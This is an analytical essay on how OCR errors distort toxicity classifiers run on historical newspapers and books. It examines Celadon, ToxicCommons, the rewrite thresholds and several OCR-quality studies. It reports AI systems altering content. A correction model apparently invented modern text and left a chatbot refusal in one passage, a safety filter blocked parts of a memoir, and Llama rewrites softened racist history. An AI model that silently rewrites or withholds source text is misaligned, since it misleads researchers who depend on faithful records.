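The classifier's sensitivity is 65 percent on the keyed text and 50 percent on the OCR text, so noise lowers it by 15 points. But of the 100 passages the classifier missed in the OCR text, it also missed 60 in the keyed text, so perfect OCR would not have prevented those misses. A researcher with only the OCR text might blame noise for all 100.

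To measure the effect of old wording, historians could rewrite the keyed passages in modern language without changing their meaning. If the classifier then caught 150 of the 200, the archaic wording would have lowered the detection rate by another 10 points. For text in other languages, also translating the passages into English would show how much the language matters. People should check that these translations are complete, because safety filters can block passages, as Gemini's did with parts of Osman Agha's memoir in Tekgürler's test.

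If the classifier still misses harm in clear modern English, the cause is probably how it defines harm. To check this, one group of readers could label the passages using the classifier's written definition, while historians separately label what they consider harmful in context. If most of the remaining misses were harmful only according to the historians, the definition would be the problem.

The effects may not simply add up. Noise could do more damage to an old spelling than to a modern one, since the classifier has less chance of recognizing a rare word with a wrong letter. To test for this, researchers could print the modernized passages in the old typeface, damage the images in the same way, and run OCR on them. They would then compare

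noise effect on old wording = sensitivity(keyed, old) − sensitivity(OCR, old)

with

noise effect on modern wording = sensitivity(keyed, modern) − sensitivity(OCR, modern)

If the first number is larger, part of the loss in sensitivity comes from noise and archaic wording in combination and can't be attributed to either alone. Repeating the comparisons on harmless passages, with false positive rates in place of sensitivity, would show what causes false alarms.

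A weaker design compares OCR text with clean text from other works of the same period. *Wieszcz-XIX* does this for old Polish print, using software that flags words that look misread. The software flagged 1.83 percent of words in scanned texts and 0.26 percent in clean transcriptions. The developers took the lower figure as the rate of false alarms on genuine old Polish and attributed the remaining 1.57 percentage points to OCR. The comparison allows for old spelling, but the two sources contain different works, so some of the gap could come from their content. This would be a bigger problem for harm scores, because one source might really contain more hatred.

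The full design would require a lot of reading, mainly because harmful passages are rare. According to Sabadin and colleagues, if the usual error rate is 10 percent, about 200 cases per language give an 80 percent chance of detecting a language whose error rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. Four languages and three periods make 12 strata, which would need 2,400 harmful passages at 200 each. If 5 percent of passages are harmful, people would have to read about 48,000 passages to find that many.

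Measuring noise within one stratum usually takes fewer passages, since each passage is compared with itself. But passages from the same page share stains and often an author, so 200 passages from ten pages would be much less informative than 200 from different newspapers. Letting a classifier choose which passages people read would save time, but it would leave out the harm the classifier misses.

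A search found no study in any language that ran a safety classifier on hand-typed and OCR versions of the same historical pages and reported its missed harms and false alarms. Much of the necessary text already exists. *CHURRO* lists newspaper collections from Austria, France and Finland, including Swedish-language pages, with carefully corrected text that together spans the 18th to the early 20th century. *MultiOCR-QA* (2025) pairs raw OCR with corrected historical text in English, French and German to test how well language models answer questions. The descriptions of these collections mention no harm labels, so the main remaining work would be to read and label the pages.

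## A toxicity classifier built for historical text and what its scores show

Arnett and colleagues built Celadon in 2024 because a classifier made for the modern web did badly on Common Corpus. They trained it on ToxicCommons, their set of two million labelled passages from old books and newspapers. Other developers have since used Celadon to judge how much harmful text a collection contains. Its published accuracy measures only how often it agrees with Llama 3.1, the language model that labelled the passages.

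### Two million passages, corrected before labelling

Arnett and colleagues took the passages from 13 collections in nine languages. US newspapers, US books, French newspapers and French books supplied 250,000 passages each, so English and French make up half of the set. German, Spanish and Italian have 200,000 each, and Polish, Portuguese, Dutch and Latin have 100,000 each. All nine languages use the Latin alphabet, and none of the collections covers the Greek, Russian or Arabic books in Common Corpus.

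Before labelling, the researchers ran several of the collections through OCRonos, a program PleIAs built from the language model Llama 3 to correct OCR errors. Langlais and colleagues describe OCRonos as generally faithful but acknowledge that it can rewrite badly damaged text instead of correcting it.

Something like this seems to have happened in ToxicCommons. Arnett and colleagues print ten passages that received the highest score in some dimension. All are supposedly from US newspapers, which in Common Corpus end in 1963, but one describes a terrorist leader who was "radicalized online" and recruits on social media. Another, a violent anti-Catholic forgery presented as a Jesuit oath, ends with a chatbot's refusal, "I can't fulfill that request", and an offer to help with something else. The correction program is a likely source of both the modern terrorist description and the refusal,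 though the researchers don't discuss either.

Both passages with top scores for disability bias also read like modern prose. If a program invented them, their labels describe harmful text that never appeared in a newspaper. Ten examples are too few to show how common such passages are among the two million, but a few hundred would matter a great deal in the rarest categories.

### A scale tested on a few newspaper passages

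The researchers report that people labelled only 15 passages, all from US newspapers, although the appendix prints 17. They used these labels to compare language models and refine the instructions for Llama. They could not afford to pay people to check the rest.

The researchers told Llama to score text from 0 to 3 in six categories, judging implicit bias rather than the amount of vulgar language. They later merged race and origin, which left five categories. Scores of this kind should depend less on whether OCR preserved a single slur, but a passage whose only harmful element is a slur may get a 0.

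The human labels are hard to reconcile with the scale. A newspaper column on how women can stay slender got a 3 for gender bias, the same score as open hatred. A report of a man who hit his bride to show her who would run the house got a 1, because the bride was telling the story in a divorce court. A report about four drunken Native Americans has an origin score of 0 in one appendix and 2 in another.

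Arnett and colleagues judged that Llama's scores aligned well with the human labels, but they print only two comparisons. On a passage about labour in the American South, Llama's scores matched the human ones in every category. On the report about the Native Americans, Llama gave 3 for race and 2 for violence, while people gave 0 for both. Adding worked examples to the instructions tended to push scores higher still, so the researchers left them out.

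The hand-labelled passages are full of misreadings such as "flold-honds" for "field-hands", while the printed examples of text that Llama labelled contain almost none. So the researchers checked Llama on noisier text than much of what it later labelled.

### Five scores from one small model

Celadon is based on DeBERTa-v3-small, a text model that converts a passage into numbers. Five separate output layers (heads), one for each dimension, turn those numbers into probabilities for the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3. Arnett and colleagues give its length limit as 512 characters, but they probably mean tokens.

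Most old print is harmless, so a random sample would have given the model few harmful examples to learn from. The researchers instead kept equal numbers of passages with a total score of 0 and passages with a total of 1 or more, and trained Celadon on 640,808 of them. Even so, only 325 of these scored 3 for disability bias.

They also weighted the mistakes. For each dimension, training tries to reduce

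loss = −wᵢ log pᵢ

where i is Llama's score for the passage, pᵢ is the probability that Celadon gives to that score, and wᵢ is a weight. The weights come from the confusion matrix, a table that counts how often Celadon gave each score to passages with each label:

wᵢ = 4 × log(1 + Eᵢ) / Σₖ log(1 + Eₖ)

Eᵢ is the number of passages labelled i that Celadon scored differently, plus the number it wrongly scored i. The weights change with these counts during training.

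Langlais and colleagues say the weighting is meant to handle the imbalance between common and rare scores. Developers usually do this by giving more weight to mistakes on rare classes. But this formula uses error counts instead of error rates, and a rare score usually produces few errors even when the model often gets it wrong. Applied to Celadon's test results for disability bias, the formula would give weights of 1.23, 1.21, 0.98 and 0.58 for the scores 0 to 3. A mistake on the most hateful passages would therefore count about half as much as a mistake on harmless ones.

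### Why the accuracy looks so high

Arnett and colleagues tested Celadon on about 133,000 other passages that Llama had labelled. Plain accuracy is the share of passages to which Celadon and Llama gave the same score. The table compares it with the accuracy, calculated from the published counts, of a classifier that always answers 0.

| Dimension | Passages labelled 3 | Plain accuracy | Accuracy of always answering 0 | Weighted accuracy |
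|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and origin | 2,565 | 95.1% | 92.0% | 73.4% |
| Gender and sexuality | 266 | 95.5% | 93.3% | 71.4% |
| Religion | 1,610 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 72.9% |
| Disability | 76 | 98.5% | 98.0% | 69.7% |
| Violence | 6,118 | 79.9% | 62.6% | 74.5% |

For disability bias, Celadon's 98.5 percent is only half a point better than never finding any bias at all. The researchers themselves call such figures misleading and prefer weighted accuracy, which gives each of the four scores equal importance:

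weighted accuracy = (r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + r₃) / 4

Here r₀ is the share of passages labelled 0 that Celadon also scored 0, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the same shares for labels 1, 2 and 3. For disability bias the four shares are 99.3, 57.4, 57.6 and 64.5 percent, which average 69.7. A classifier that scores every passage 0 would average 25 percent. Violence has the lowest plain accuracy but the highest weighted accuracy, because Llama labelled more than a third of the test passages as containing some violence and Celadon had many examples to train on.

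The 64.5 percent figure for the worst disability bias comes from only 76 passages. The test set also has the same artificial balance as the training set. In a real collection, where harmless passages are far more common, a larger share of Celadon's alarms would be false.

### Scores that come out too low

Arnett and colleagues report that Celadon's wrong scores are most often one level below the label. They see this as an advantage, because both Llama and Celadon could be oversensitive. A violent passage scored 2 instead of 3 still shows up as violent.

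Their counts support this description for religion and violence, but not for race. Of the 2,565 passages that Llama gave the top score for racism, Celadon scored 253 one level too low and 544 (21 percent) at 0, meaning no racism. For violence, Celadon scored 4 percent of the passages with Llama's top score at 0. The results for disability bias resemble those for race, with Celadon scoring 18 of the 76 top-scored passages at 0.

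Celadon also scores passages too high more often than too low in every dimension except disability. Most of the passages it scores too high are harmless, because there are so many harmless passages. In the violence test, 10,865 passages labelled 0 received a 1.

### Keep, warn or rewrite

The five scores and their total determine what happens to a passage.

| Scores | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Total of 0 to 3, with no single score of 3 | Keep the passage unchanged |
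| Total of 4 to 6, or one score of 3 and zeros elsewhere | Add a content warning |
| Total of 7 or more | Have Llama examine the passage and rewrite it if necessary |

No dimension can contribute more than 3 points, so a passage needs harm in at least three dimensions to reach 7. An article that called for killing people of another race could score 3 for race and 3 for violence, and would get only a warning. Extreme hatred confined to one or two dimensions therefore stays in the training data, while a passage with moderate scores in four dimensions could be rewritten.

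*Detoxifying the Commons* reports that PleIAs rewrote only about 1 percent of the data. The post does not show that the procedure makes models less harmful and leaves that to future work.

The two rewrites that Arnett and colleagues print change the historical record. In the passage about John Mercer Langston, the government's skill at "disposing of" Black officials becomes skill at "addressing the concerns of African American leaders", and an allegation that politicians "stole votes" becomes an allegation that they "mishandled votes". The other passage criticizes white Southerners for leaving manual labour to Black people. The rewrite replaces the two groups with "wealthy landowners" and "laborers", which removes both the racial hierarchy and the criticism of it.

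Neither passage would qualify for rewriting based on its human scores. The first, with a total of 3, would get a warning, and the second, with a total of 2, would stay unchanged.

The second rewrite also shows how OCR errors can affect this step. The newspaper accused some white Southerners of "pure cassodnuss", probably an OCR error for "cussedness", meaning stubbornness. Llama changed it to "pure laziness".

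### One scale, several meanings

Later projects have interpreted Celadon's scores in very different ways. Celadon scores each dimension from 0 to 3, but *The German Commons* (2025) took the scale to run from 0 to 7, with 0 to 3 meaning "non-toxic". It ran Celadon on 385,467 paragraphs from its collection of 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, much of it from old newspapers and books. It found no score above 3 in any dimension and concluded that the collection contains very little harmful text, but even a collection made up entirely of hate speech would have no scores above 3.

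The same results are less reassuring when read on the correct scale. About 1 percent of the paragraphs got the top score for racial bias, and another 4 percent got a 2, meaning clearly biased beliefs. Some of these are probably false alarms. The project sampled up to 10,000 paragraphs from each source regardless of its size, so the percentages don't describe the collection as a whole.

Weights & Biases' *Toxicity Scorer* uses Celadon to check modern text. It flags anything with a score of 2 in one dimension or a total of 5. The company says this reduces false positives compared with the original thresholds, but lowering a threshold can only add to the flagged texts. In the company's tests on Wikipedia comments and OpenAI moderation examples, Celadon did well for its size. This is mildly encouraging because Langlais and colleagues had warned that Celadon might not work on web text without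 adaptation, but neither test included OCR text.

*Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual language model, used labels similar to those in ToxicCommons to train a separate classifier for each language. It counted any total above 0 as harmful. The project then removed the highest-scoring 5 percent of web documents in each language, regardless of how much hatred they contained.

Suppose a passage scores 3 for race and 0 in every other category. Arnett and colleagues would add a warning, Weights & Biases would flag it, *Apertus* would count it as harmful, and *The German Commons* would call it non-toxic. A reported rate of toxic text is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

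### Harm that the labels cannot record

Llama labelled the text that OCR and the correction program produced, without access to the original page. If OCR had made a threat unrecognizable, Llama would have given the passage a 0. Training would then teach Celadon to score such passages 0, and the test would count that score as correct.

Labels made from OCR text can make the test results look better on worse scans. Suppose 100 printed passages are hateful, OCR errors make 30 of them unrecognizable as hateful, and Celadon catches 50 of the other 70. The measured detection rate would be 71 percent, although the true rate is 50 percent. If OCR errors obscured 60 passages and Celadon caught 30 of the other 40, the measured rate would rise to 75 percent while the true rate fell to 30 percent. Labels made from page images would avoid this problem.

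Arnett and colleagues report accuracy only for the test set as a whole. A breakdown by text quality might at least show where Celadon and Llama disagree. PleIAs' *Celadon Toxicity Classifier*, the page that accompanies the model, lists the nine languages but gives no accuracy for any of them. Neither source separates the results by period. Half of the training passages are in English or French, so the overall figures could be high even if Celadon performs poorly in Polish or Latin.

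*Detoxifying the Commons* shows how often Llama gave each score in each collection. US newspapers, US books, French books and the Italian collection had the highest scores. The paper suggests using the dataset to study how harmful language varied between languages and over time, but the American texts may score high partly because they have cleaner OCR or because Llama recognizes bias best in English.

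### The study cited for the effect of OCR errors

Arnett and colleagues cite the study by Borenstein and colleagues for a claim about OCR errors and for the claim that toxicity classifiers do poorly on historical text. The study used no toxicity classifier, so it cannot support either claim.

To measure how Caribbean newspapers associated race and gender with ideas such as work, crime and family, Borenstein and colleagues first had to choose a way of training word embeddings on 5.9 million sentences of noisy text. They trained each version five times and checked how much a word's 20 nearest neighbours overlapped between runs. Splitting words into pieces gave the most stable neighbours, with an overlap of up to 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose a version that kept words whole, which had an overlap of 0.59 but was much better at placing misspelled words near the correct ones.

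The details suggest that software can learn a misspelling if it occurs often enough. The chosen version ignored any word that occurred fewer than 20 times, which excluded about a quarter of the 110 test misspellings. About 86 percent of the rest had the correct word among their five nearest neighbours. Raising the minimum to 100 occurrences excluded many more misspellings and lowered the overall success rate from 64 to 48 percent.

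This was also an easy test, because the researchers picked the misspellings from the 1,000 most frequent words that were not in an English dictionary. They include "houfe" for "house" and "mujesty" for "majesty". An unusual misreading of a rare insult might occur only once, so the software would have no chance to learn it.

The study comes closest to the claim about OCR errors in a remark about F-coref, a program that finds the people in a text and the words that refer to them. Two of the researchers checked its output for 56 people or things and found it satisfactory, especially in shorter texts with fewer OCR errors. They give no error rates for clean and noisy text.

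## Measuring text quality and the damage it does

Researchers have measured how OCR errors affect search, name recognition, topic sorting and other kinds of text analysis, but not how they affect harm labels. They run the same software on OCR text and on a hand-typed or corrected version, then compare the results. Most archives have no corrected text, so libraries and developers often estimate quality from the OCR text alone. This costs much less, but the estimate can depend on the language and age of the text as well as on the errors.

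### Six tasks on the same newspaper articles

*Assessing the Impact of OCR Quality on Downstream NLP Tasks*, a 2020 study by Daniel van Strien and colleagues, covers six tasks and uses 30,509 newspaper articles. Some are from the *Sydney Morning Herald* of 1842 to 1945 and had been corrected by readers on the National Library of Australia's website. The researchers sorted the articles into four quality bands by how similar the OCR text was to the corrected text, using the same character-based score as *CHURRO*. Similarity was more than 90 percent in the best band and at most 70 percent in the worst.

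| Task | Best band | Worst band |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing names of people (F1) | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Recognizing countries, cities and other political places (F1) | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Finding grammatical links between neighbouring words | 82% | 57% |
| Finding links between words more than five positions apart | 57% | 9% |
| Articles a search returns, relative to the corrected text | 85% | 43% |
| Articles sorted into the matching topic | 42% | 20% |

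For names and grammar, the researchers treated the software's output on the corrected text as the right answer, so the figures measure how much OCR errors change the output, not how often the software is right. The figures probably understate the damage, because the researchers could compare only words they had matched between the OCR text and the corrected text. They matched 78 percent of words in the best band and 30 percent in the worst, so many badly misread words were left out.

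The software split text into sentences poorly even in articles that were mostly correct, because one wrong character can break a sentence in two. In the grammar test, text errors did the most damage to links between distant words. These links often connect a verb to its subject, so the software fails to identify who did what.

The search test works most like a word list. The table's search percentages are calculated from ratios that van Strien and colleagues report for 2,949 common nouns. In the two middle bands, searches of the OCR text returned 74 and 59 percent as many articles as searches of the corrected text. Some of those articles were false matches, so the searches found an even smaller share of the right articles.

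To find topics, the researchers used a program that groups words that tend to occur together. The topics it found in OCR text differed from those in the corrected text, but they still looked sensible, and the usual quality scores for such programs did not reveal the difference. For this kind of analysis, the researchers recommend text that is at least 80 percent correct, and ideally more than 90 percent. They do not report how closely two runs on the same clean text would agree, so chance may explain part of the difference.

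In the last task, they trained an existing set of word embeddings further on each version. The resulting embeddings matched more closely on which words are similar when the articles came from the two better bands.

### A quality threshold does not hold for every word

*Quantifying the impact of dirty OCR on historical text analysis* (Hill and Hengchen, 2019) compares OCR text with hand-keyed text for 2,231 documents, totaling 336,651 pages, from Eighteenth Century Collections Online, a collection of about 200,000 scanned volumes. On the average page, 74 percent of the words in the OCR text were correct, and the OCR text contained 81 percent of the words in the keyed text. The comparison used word counts and ignored word positions, so two opposite mistakes on a page could cancel out.

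They then grouped the pages by F1 and tried several kinds of analysis. Once F1 reached 75 percent, the software identified a book's author correctly 92 to 94 percent of the time, and cleaner text barely improved the result. These figures exclude tests in which the software also failed on the keyed text.

Topics also changed little. All 65 topics in the keyed books reappeared among the 77 in the OCR text. For a topic about insects, 28 of the 30 leading words were the same in both versions, and the two missing words, "genus" and "shell", both contain an s.

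This result came from a different test than the newspaper result, which looks worse. Hill and Hengchen compared the topics of a whole collection, while van Strien and colleagues checked how each article was sorted. A developer who filters training data needs individual texts to be sorted correctly.

Pairs of words that occur together unusually often, such as "public nuisance", were more fragile. On pages with an F1 of 60 to 65 percent, the number of pairs that appeared in only one version was 54 percent of the number in the keyed text. The figure was still 29 percent at an F1 of 80 to 85 percent, and it fell to 4 percent at an F1 above 95 percent.

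Individual words differed even more. The researchers looked for words used in similar ways to a given word. For "king", the OCR text produced good matches, such as "lord" and "son", even on pages with an F1 of only 60 percent. For "princess", misreadings and mismatches dominated until F1 reached 85 percent. The software had not learned the long s, and s was the only letter that made a word significantly more likely to be wrong. An insult with a long s could therefore be unreadable on pages that are good enough for almost every other purpose.

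A whole book's average can also mislead. The share of correct words typically differed by 54 percentage points between the best and worst pages of a single document.

### Language models in four languages

Todorov and Colavizza (2022), in *An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models*, extended the comparison to four languages. They trained each model twice from scratch, once on OCR text and once on corrected text. For every word, they listed the k most similar words in each model and calculated

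overlap = (words on both lists) / k

| Language | Corpus, million characters | CER | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 10.6 | 6.4% | 19.3% |
| English | 6.6 | 7.5% | 14.6% |
| German | 15.9 | 24.0% | 81.3% |
| Dutch | 0.7 | 28.6% | 53.6% |

For French, the best models had an overlap above 80 percent when each list held the closest 5 percent of the vocabulary. For German, they reached that level only when each list held the closest 55 percent, where chance alone would give an overlap of 55 percent. The German text had far more errors, so the results do not show that German models are more sensitive to noise. The German error rates come from only the 17 percent of documents whose two versions lined up.

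Simple models based on word counts or word embeddings usually changed less than BERT, except in German. But overlap measures how stable the models are, not how good they are. Todorov and Colavizza point out that a ready-made model given no further training would get a perfect score, which is one reason they trained from scratch. They did not test the models on any practical task.

All the models except BERT and its smaller variant excluded words that occurred fewer than five times, and the researchers compared only words in the vocabularies of both versions. A rare slur, or one that OCR always misread, would not have affected the result.

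### Is a safety classifier like the tasks that tolerate noise?

The tasks that tolerate OCR errors draw on many words at once. An author's habits show in hundreds of common words, so losing a fifth of them matters little. Ordinary document classification seems to work the same way. A project at the Dutch national library's KB Lab found that OCR errors did not generally harm classification or topic analysis, and results on OCR text were sometimes better.

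This is encouraging for safety classifiers, but average accuracy can hide missed harmful text when such text is rare. Suppose 5 percent of articles are harmful and noise lowers the classifier's sensitivity from 80 to 50 percent. If false alarms stay the same, overall accuracy falls by only 1.5 points. A test that reported only accuracy would show little damage, although the classifier now misses half of the harmful articles.

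Noise may interfere no more with detecting an openly hateful editorial than with identifying a topic, but detecting a single slur is more like searching for one word. To tell whether a writer endorses a statement or quotes someone else, a classifier needs the links between distant words, which noise damages most. The advice to use text that is at least 80 percent correct comes from topic analysis, and nothing in these studies supports applying it to single slurs.

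### Estimating quality without a correct text

The simplest estimate of text quality is the share of words that appear in a dictionary. For the English newspapers, van Strien and colleagues found that this share rose with the similarity between the OCR and corrected versions. This measure treats a word with one wrong letter the same as a word with ten, but a library can calculate it for millions of pages.

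Most OCR engines also output a confidence score for each page or word. Hill and Hengchen found that pages with higher scores tended to have fewer errors, but the scores overstated the engine's accuracy. Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the page. At the Dutch national library, the engine gave a higher score to any word on a list of modern Dutch words. The library later switched to a list with historical spellings, and nobody can now reconstruct which list applied to which pages.

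Even the length of a text is unreliable. Liimatta (2024), in *OCR quality and the resilience of algorithmic identification of linguistic register features*, found that the OCR text of 18th-century books had more words than the keyed text, mainly because of false spaces, and that the surplus grew as OCR quality fell. If a newspaper has 100 insults in 100,000 words and false spaces raise the count to 110,000, the rate drops from 1 to 0.91 per thousand words even if OCR reads every insult correctly. Character counts were much more stable, but both counts became useless when the OCR engine's confidence fell below about 75 to 80 percent.

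Beyene and Dancy describe a broader method that combines scores for the text's coherence, its repetition and the differences between its regions. It could catch repeated text from a model stuck in a loop, but the coherence score might be high for a vision-language model that replaces unreadable text with fluent inventions. *OCR-Quality* (2025) provides 1,000 pages, in Chinese, English and a mix of languages, with quality ratings from people. Developers can use them to test how well an automatic estimate agrees with human judgement on single pages.

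### Correct Finnish that looks like bad OCR

Kettunen and Pääkkönen show how much a dictionary score can depend on the language. English words have few endings, so a dictionary contains most of the forms a newspaper prints. Finnish words have many endings, so a simple dictionary would reject many correct forms. Kettunen and Pääkkönen therefore used programs that break a word into a base form and endings before looking it up.

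These programs were built for modern Finnish, so the researchers also ran them on old texts that editors had prepared, which should contain few OCR errors.

| Finnish text | Words recognized |
|---|---|
| Edited texts, mostly 15th to 18th century | 49% |
| Edited texts, 19th century | 86% |
| OCR newspapers up to 1850 | 66% |
| OCR newspapers, 1851 to 1910 | 69% |

The edited older texts scored 20 points lower than the error-filled newspapers of 1851 to 1910. A developer who kept only documents with at least 60 percent recognized words would discard most of the clean early Finnish and keep much of the noisy later print. The same bias appears among dictionaries published within a few decades of each other. The program recognized 43 percent of the entries in one from 1826, 49 percent in one from 1838, and more than 70 percent in two from 1853 and 1865.

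Many of the false alarms arose because Finnish printers often used w where modern Finnish has v. Among the million most common word forms in the newspapers, the program rejected 97 percent of the words with a w. After the researchers changed w to v, it rejected only 31 percent of them and recognized about 52 million words it had counted as errors.

The program also accepted "mli", probably an OCR error, as a Roman numeral. It rejected the correct old word "huutain" but accepted the two pieces left when a line break split it, so the OCR error improved the quality score.

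After allowing for old spellings and unknown words, Kettunen and Pääkkönen estimated that 74 to 75 percent of the newspaper words were correct. The estimate depends on a rough guess about how many correct words the program would reject. The 86 percent recognized in edited texts may be too high a standard, since a thousand very common words make up almost half of that collection. The program recognized only 76 percent of the remaining words.

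### The audit of old Polish print

The audit in *Wieszcz-XIX* uses no dictionary. Szymon Kocur, who built this corpus of Polish print from 1800 to 1918, used a program that flags four kinds of suspicious word:

- a word with a stray symbol inside it
- a word with a digit attached to a letter
- a word with a capital after a lowercase letter
- a word of four or more letters with no vowel

The program flagged 1.83 percent of 3.11 billion scanned words, mostly because of stray symbols. It also flagged 0.26 percent of 23.4 million words from Wolne Lektury, an online library of transcribed literature. Kocur treats the second figure as the false alarm rate, subtracts it from the first, and reports the remaining 1.57 percent as true corruption.

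To see what this subtraction assumes, let c be the share of scanned words that OCR corrupted, d the share of corrupted words that the program flags, and f the share of correct words that it flags by mistake. Then

flagged share = c × d + (1 − c) × f

Subtracting f leaves c × (d − f). Since f is very small, the result is close to c only if the program catches nearly every corrupted word. The subtraction also assumes that f is the same for the scans and the transcriptions.

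The program's four tests cannot detect real-word errors, because these consist of ordinary letters in a normal arrangement. The tests also miss many non-words, including "irom" and "beft". *Named Entity Recognition and Classification on Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Hamdi and colleagues, 2021) includes part of a Swiss newspaper from 1918. In it, "ravitaillement", the supply of food, seems to have become "rav .. ailfcment", and "ailfcment" would pass all four tests.

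If the program caught a third of the corrupted words, the true share would be about 4.8 percent, three times the reported share. Kocur's check by hand suggests this is plausible. In the eleven passages Kocur could correct, the word error rate was 4.7 percent, although that measure counts a split word as two errors. Kocur corrected these passages from context, without the page images, so he or she could also have missed a wrong word that fitted the sentence.

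The false alarm rate may differ between the two collections as well. Wolne Lektury is mostly literature in modernized spelling, while 94 percent of the scanned documents are issues of periodicals. Newspapers print more prices, abbreviations and tables than novels do, and the program may flag some of these even when OCR reads them perfectly. If it wrongly flagged 0.8 percent of correct newspaper words, the subtraction should give about 1.0 percent instead of 1.57.

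The control figure is also an average of uneven results. The program flagged no words in the typical Wolne Lektury document but 77 percent of the words in one, a higher share than in any scan.

Before the audit, Kocur's software had removed about a tenth of the lines in the scanned text because too few of their words were made up of letters. The 1.83 percent figure therefore describes partly cleaned text. It also misses errors in column order, because every word in a scrambled article can be spelled correctly.

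Kocur publishes a rate for each document, so the audit is still useful for finding the worst ones. But a low rate does not show that OCR preserved the words a safety classifier relies on.

### Measuring errors in the words a study uses

Traub, van Ossenbruggen and Hardman (2015) argue in *Impact Analysis of OCR Quality on Research Tasks in Digital Archives* that historians need to know how OCR errors affect their own research question. The four historians they interviewed knew that errors could bias their results but could not say by how much, and an average error rate for the archive would not have told them.

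To illustrate the problem, the researchers looked for the first mention of "Amsterdam" in the Dutch national library's digitized newspapers. A simple search found an issue from October 1642. Searching for "Amfterdam", to allow for the long s being misread as "f", found one from July 1624. They then compared 134 pages against correct transcriptions, listed the most common letter confusions, and searched for 23 more misspellings, but found nothing earlier.

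So few older pages remained that the researchers could read them by eye. An issue from 1619 named Amsterdam in a sentence that was missing from the OCR text. In the oldest newspaper in the archive, from June 1618, the OCR had misread the name as "Amfterftam", an error that had not occurred in the sample.

The engine's confidence scores did not help. In "Amfterdam", it gave the wrong f a higher score than the correct m next to it. The library also kept scores only for the letters the engine chose, not for the alternatives it rejected. Such scores can help a researcher find false matches, but they give little information about the words a search missed.

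Traub and colleagues also describe an earlier study of newspaper reports about a murder. OCR errors made little difference to the study's comparison of two groups of articles, but they made its list of the most significant words of moral judgement too incomplete and inaccurate to be useful. A safety classifier may depend on similar words.

*Measuring Mass Text Digitization Quality and Usefulness* (2009) already recommended measuring the accuracy of "significant words" as well as of all words, because people use OCR text mainly for searching. For a harm study, the significant words would be the insults, threats and group names on the word list, along with words such as "not" and "false" that can reverse a passage's meaning.

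A researcher would measure two rates for each word in each stratum:

share kept = correct matches in the OCR text / times the word was printed

share genuine = correct matches in the OCR text / all matches in the OCR text

Suppose a newspaper printed "savage" and "brute" 200 times each in the 1790s and again in the 1820s. OCR might correctly read 170 uses of "brute" in the first decade and 180 in the second. It might read only 20 uses of "savage" in the first decade but 180 in the second, because the paper had stopped using the long s by then. "Savage" would then seem to become nine times as common. Average OCR accuracy over all words would hide most of this difference.

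A trained classifier has no list of words to check, but a researcher can look for the words that decide its labels, for example by scoring a keyed passage, removing one word at a time, and noting which removals change the label from harmful to harmless. The researcher then checks whether the OCR version still has those words. A passage with enough other signs of harm keeps its label whichever single word is removed.

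Measuring how often OCR reads a rare word correctly takes a lot of keyed text. If OCR reads an insult correctly about 80 percent of the time, a researcher needs roughly 60 printed examples to measure that rate to within 10 percentage points, and more if the examples come from only a few pages. For an insult that occurs once in 20,000 words, that means 1.2 million words of keyed text. The keyed 18th-century English books have 87 million words, which is more than enough, but the Dutch texts that Todorov and Colavizza used have only about 115,000 and would contain about six examples. Searching the OCR text for more examples would not help, because the search would find only those that OCR had read correctly.

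## Repairing the text or retraining the classifier

A developer with a noisy collection can reprocess the pages with new text-recognition software, correct the existing text, or make the classifier more tolerant of errors. Any of these can raise average accuracy without narrowing the gaps between scripts, languages and periods.

Suppose a clean stratum has a character error rate of 2 percent and a noisy one has 20 percent. If misreadings were random, a six-letter insult would survive intact 89 percent of the time in the first and 26 percent in the second. A remedy that halved both error rates would raise these figures to 94 and 53 percent, narrowing the gap by about a third. A remedy that worked only on the clean stratum would widen the gap to 68 points. But if nine tenths of the collection were clean, average survival would still rise from 82 to 87 percent, making the remedy look successful.

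### Reading the pages again

Unlike repairing the text, rereading can recover words that the first OCR program lost completely. FineBooks, a collaboration between the AI company Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI, is testing whether open models can read old books well enough to replace existing OCR text. In *FineBooks*, Majstorovic and van Strien report results for 14 models on 2,165 pages that experts had transcribed. The best, dots.mocr, reached 97.6 percent accuracy, and other leading models came close. Rereading has also become cheap, with costs ranging from cents to a few dollars per thousand pages.

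The 97.6 percent is a "reading" score, which treats the long s and the modern s as the same letter. FineBooks' *BHL OCR Leaderboard* also gives a stricter score that counts them as different letters. The reading score is more relevant to a classifier trained on modern text, where "savage" is spelled with an ordinary s. The leaderboard warns that a model can transcribe full pages well and still invent text on nearly empty ones.

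All the pages come from six natural history volumes of the 18th and 19th centuries, in English, German, French and Latin. If each volume is in a single language, at least two of the four languages are represented by only one book each, so an apparent difference between languages could be a difference between books. Every volume uses roman type. The test has no blackletter, handwriting, newspapers or non-Latin scripts, so it leaves out most of the material that older OCR read worst.

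Majstorovic and van Strien conclude that the models are generally good enough to improve large training collections. That seems fair for books like these, which come from the Biodiversity Heritage Library. FineBooks plans to reread about 200,000 items from the same library. A developer who added the new text to a collection but kept the old text of everything else would widen the gap between roman-type books and blackletter newspapers.

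The Boston newspaper release used dots.mocr on much harder pages, but Cargnelutti and colleagues report no character error rate, so they don't show how much accuracy improved in any language. The model produced 15 percent more characters than Tesseract from the same scans, but fewer different words per piece of text (64 against 69), probably because Tesseract's misreadings created spurious words. Both figures suggest an improvement, though a model that invents text also produces more characters. A third measure, which compares the number of words with the number of tokens, rose only from 86.85 to 87.35, but it is a poor guide to old or foreign text because unusual vocabulary can lower it. Digital Commonwealth's *Historical Newspapers Dataset Released* calls the new text more accurate, but its only example is the English funeral notice from 1910.

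Of the pieces of text that have a language label, 97.6 percent are English, 1.2 percent Yiddish, 0.6 percent German, 0.5 percent Swedish and 0.1 percent French. The release could have failed on every Yiddish page without visibly changing the totals. The language labels would not reveal such a failure either, because the researchers' language detector does not support Yiddish and they took that label from the catalogue record for each issue. A piece could carry the label even if dots.mocr had transcribed it in Latin letters.

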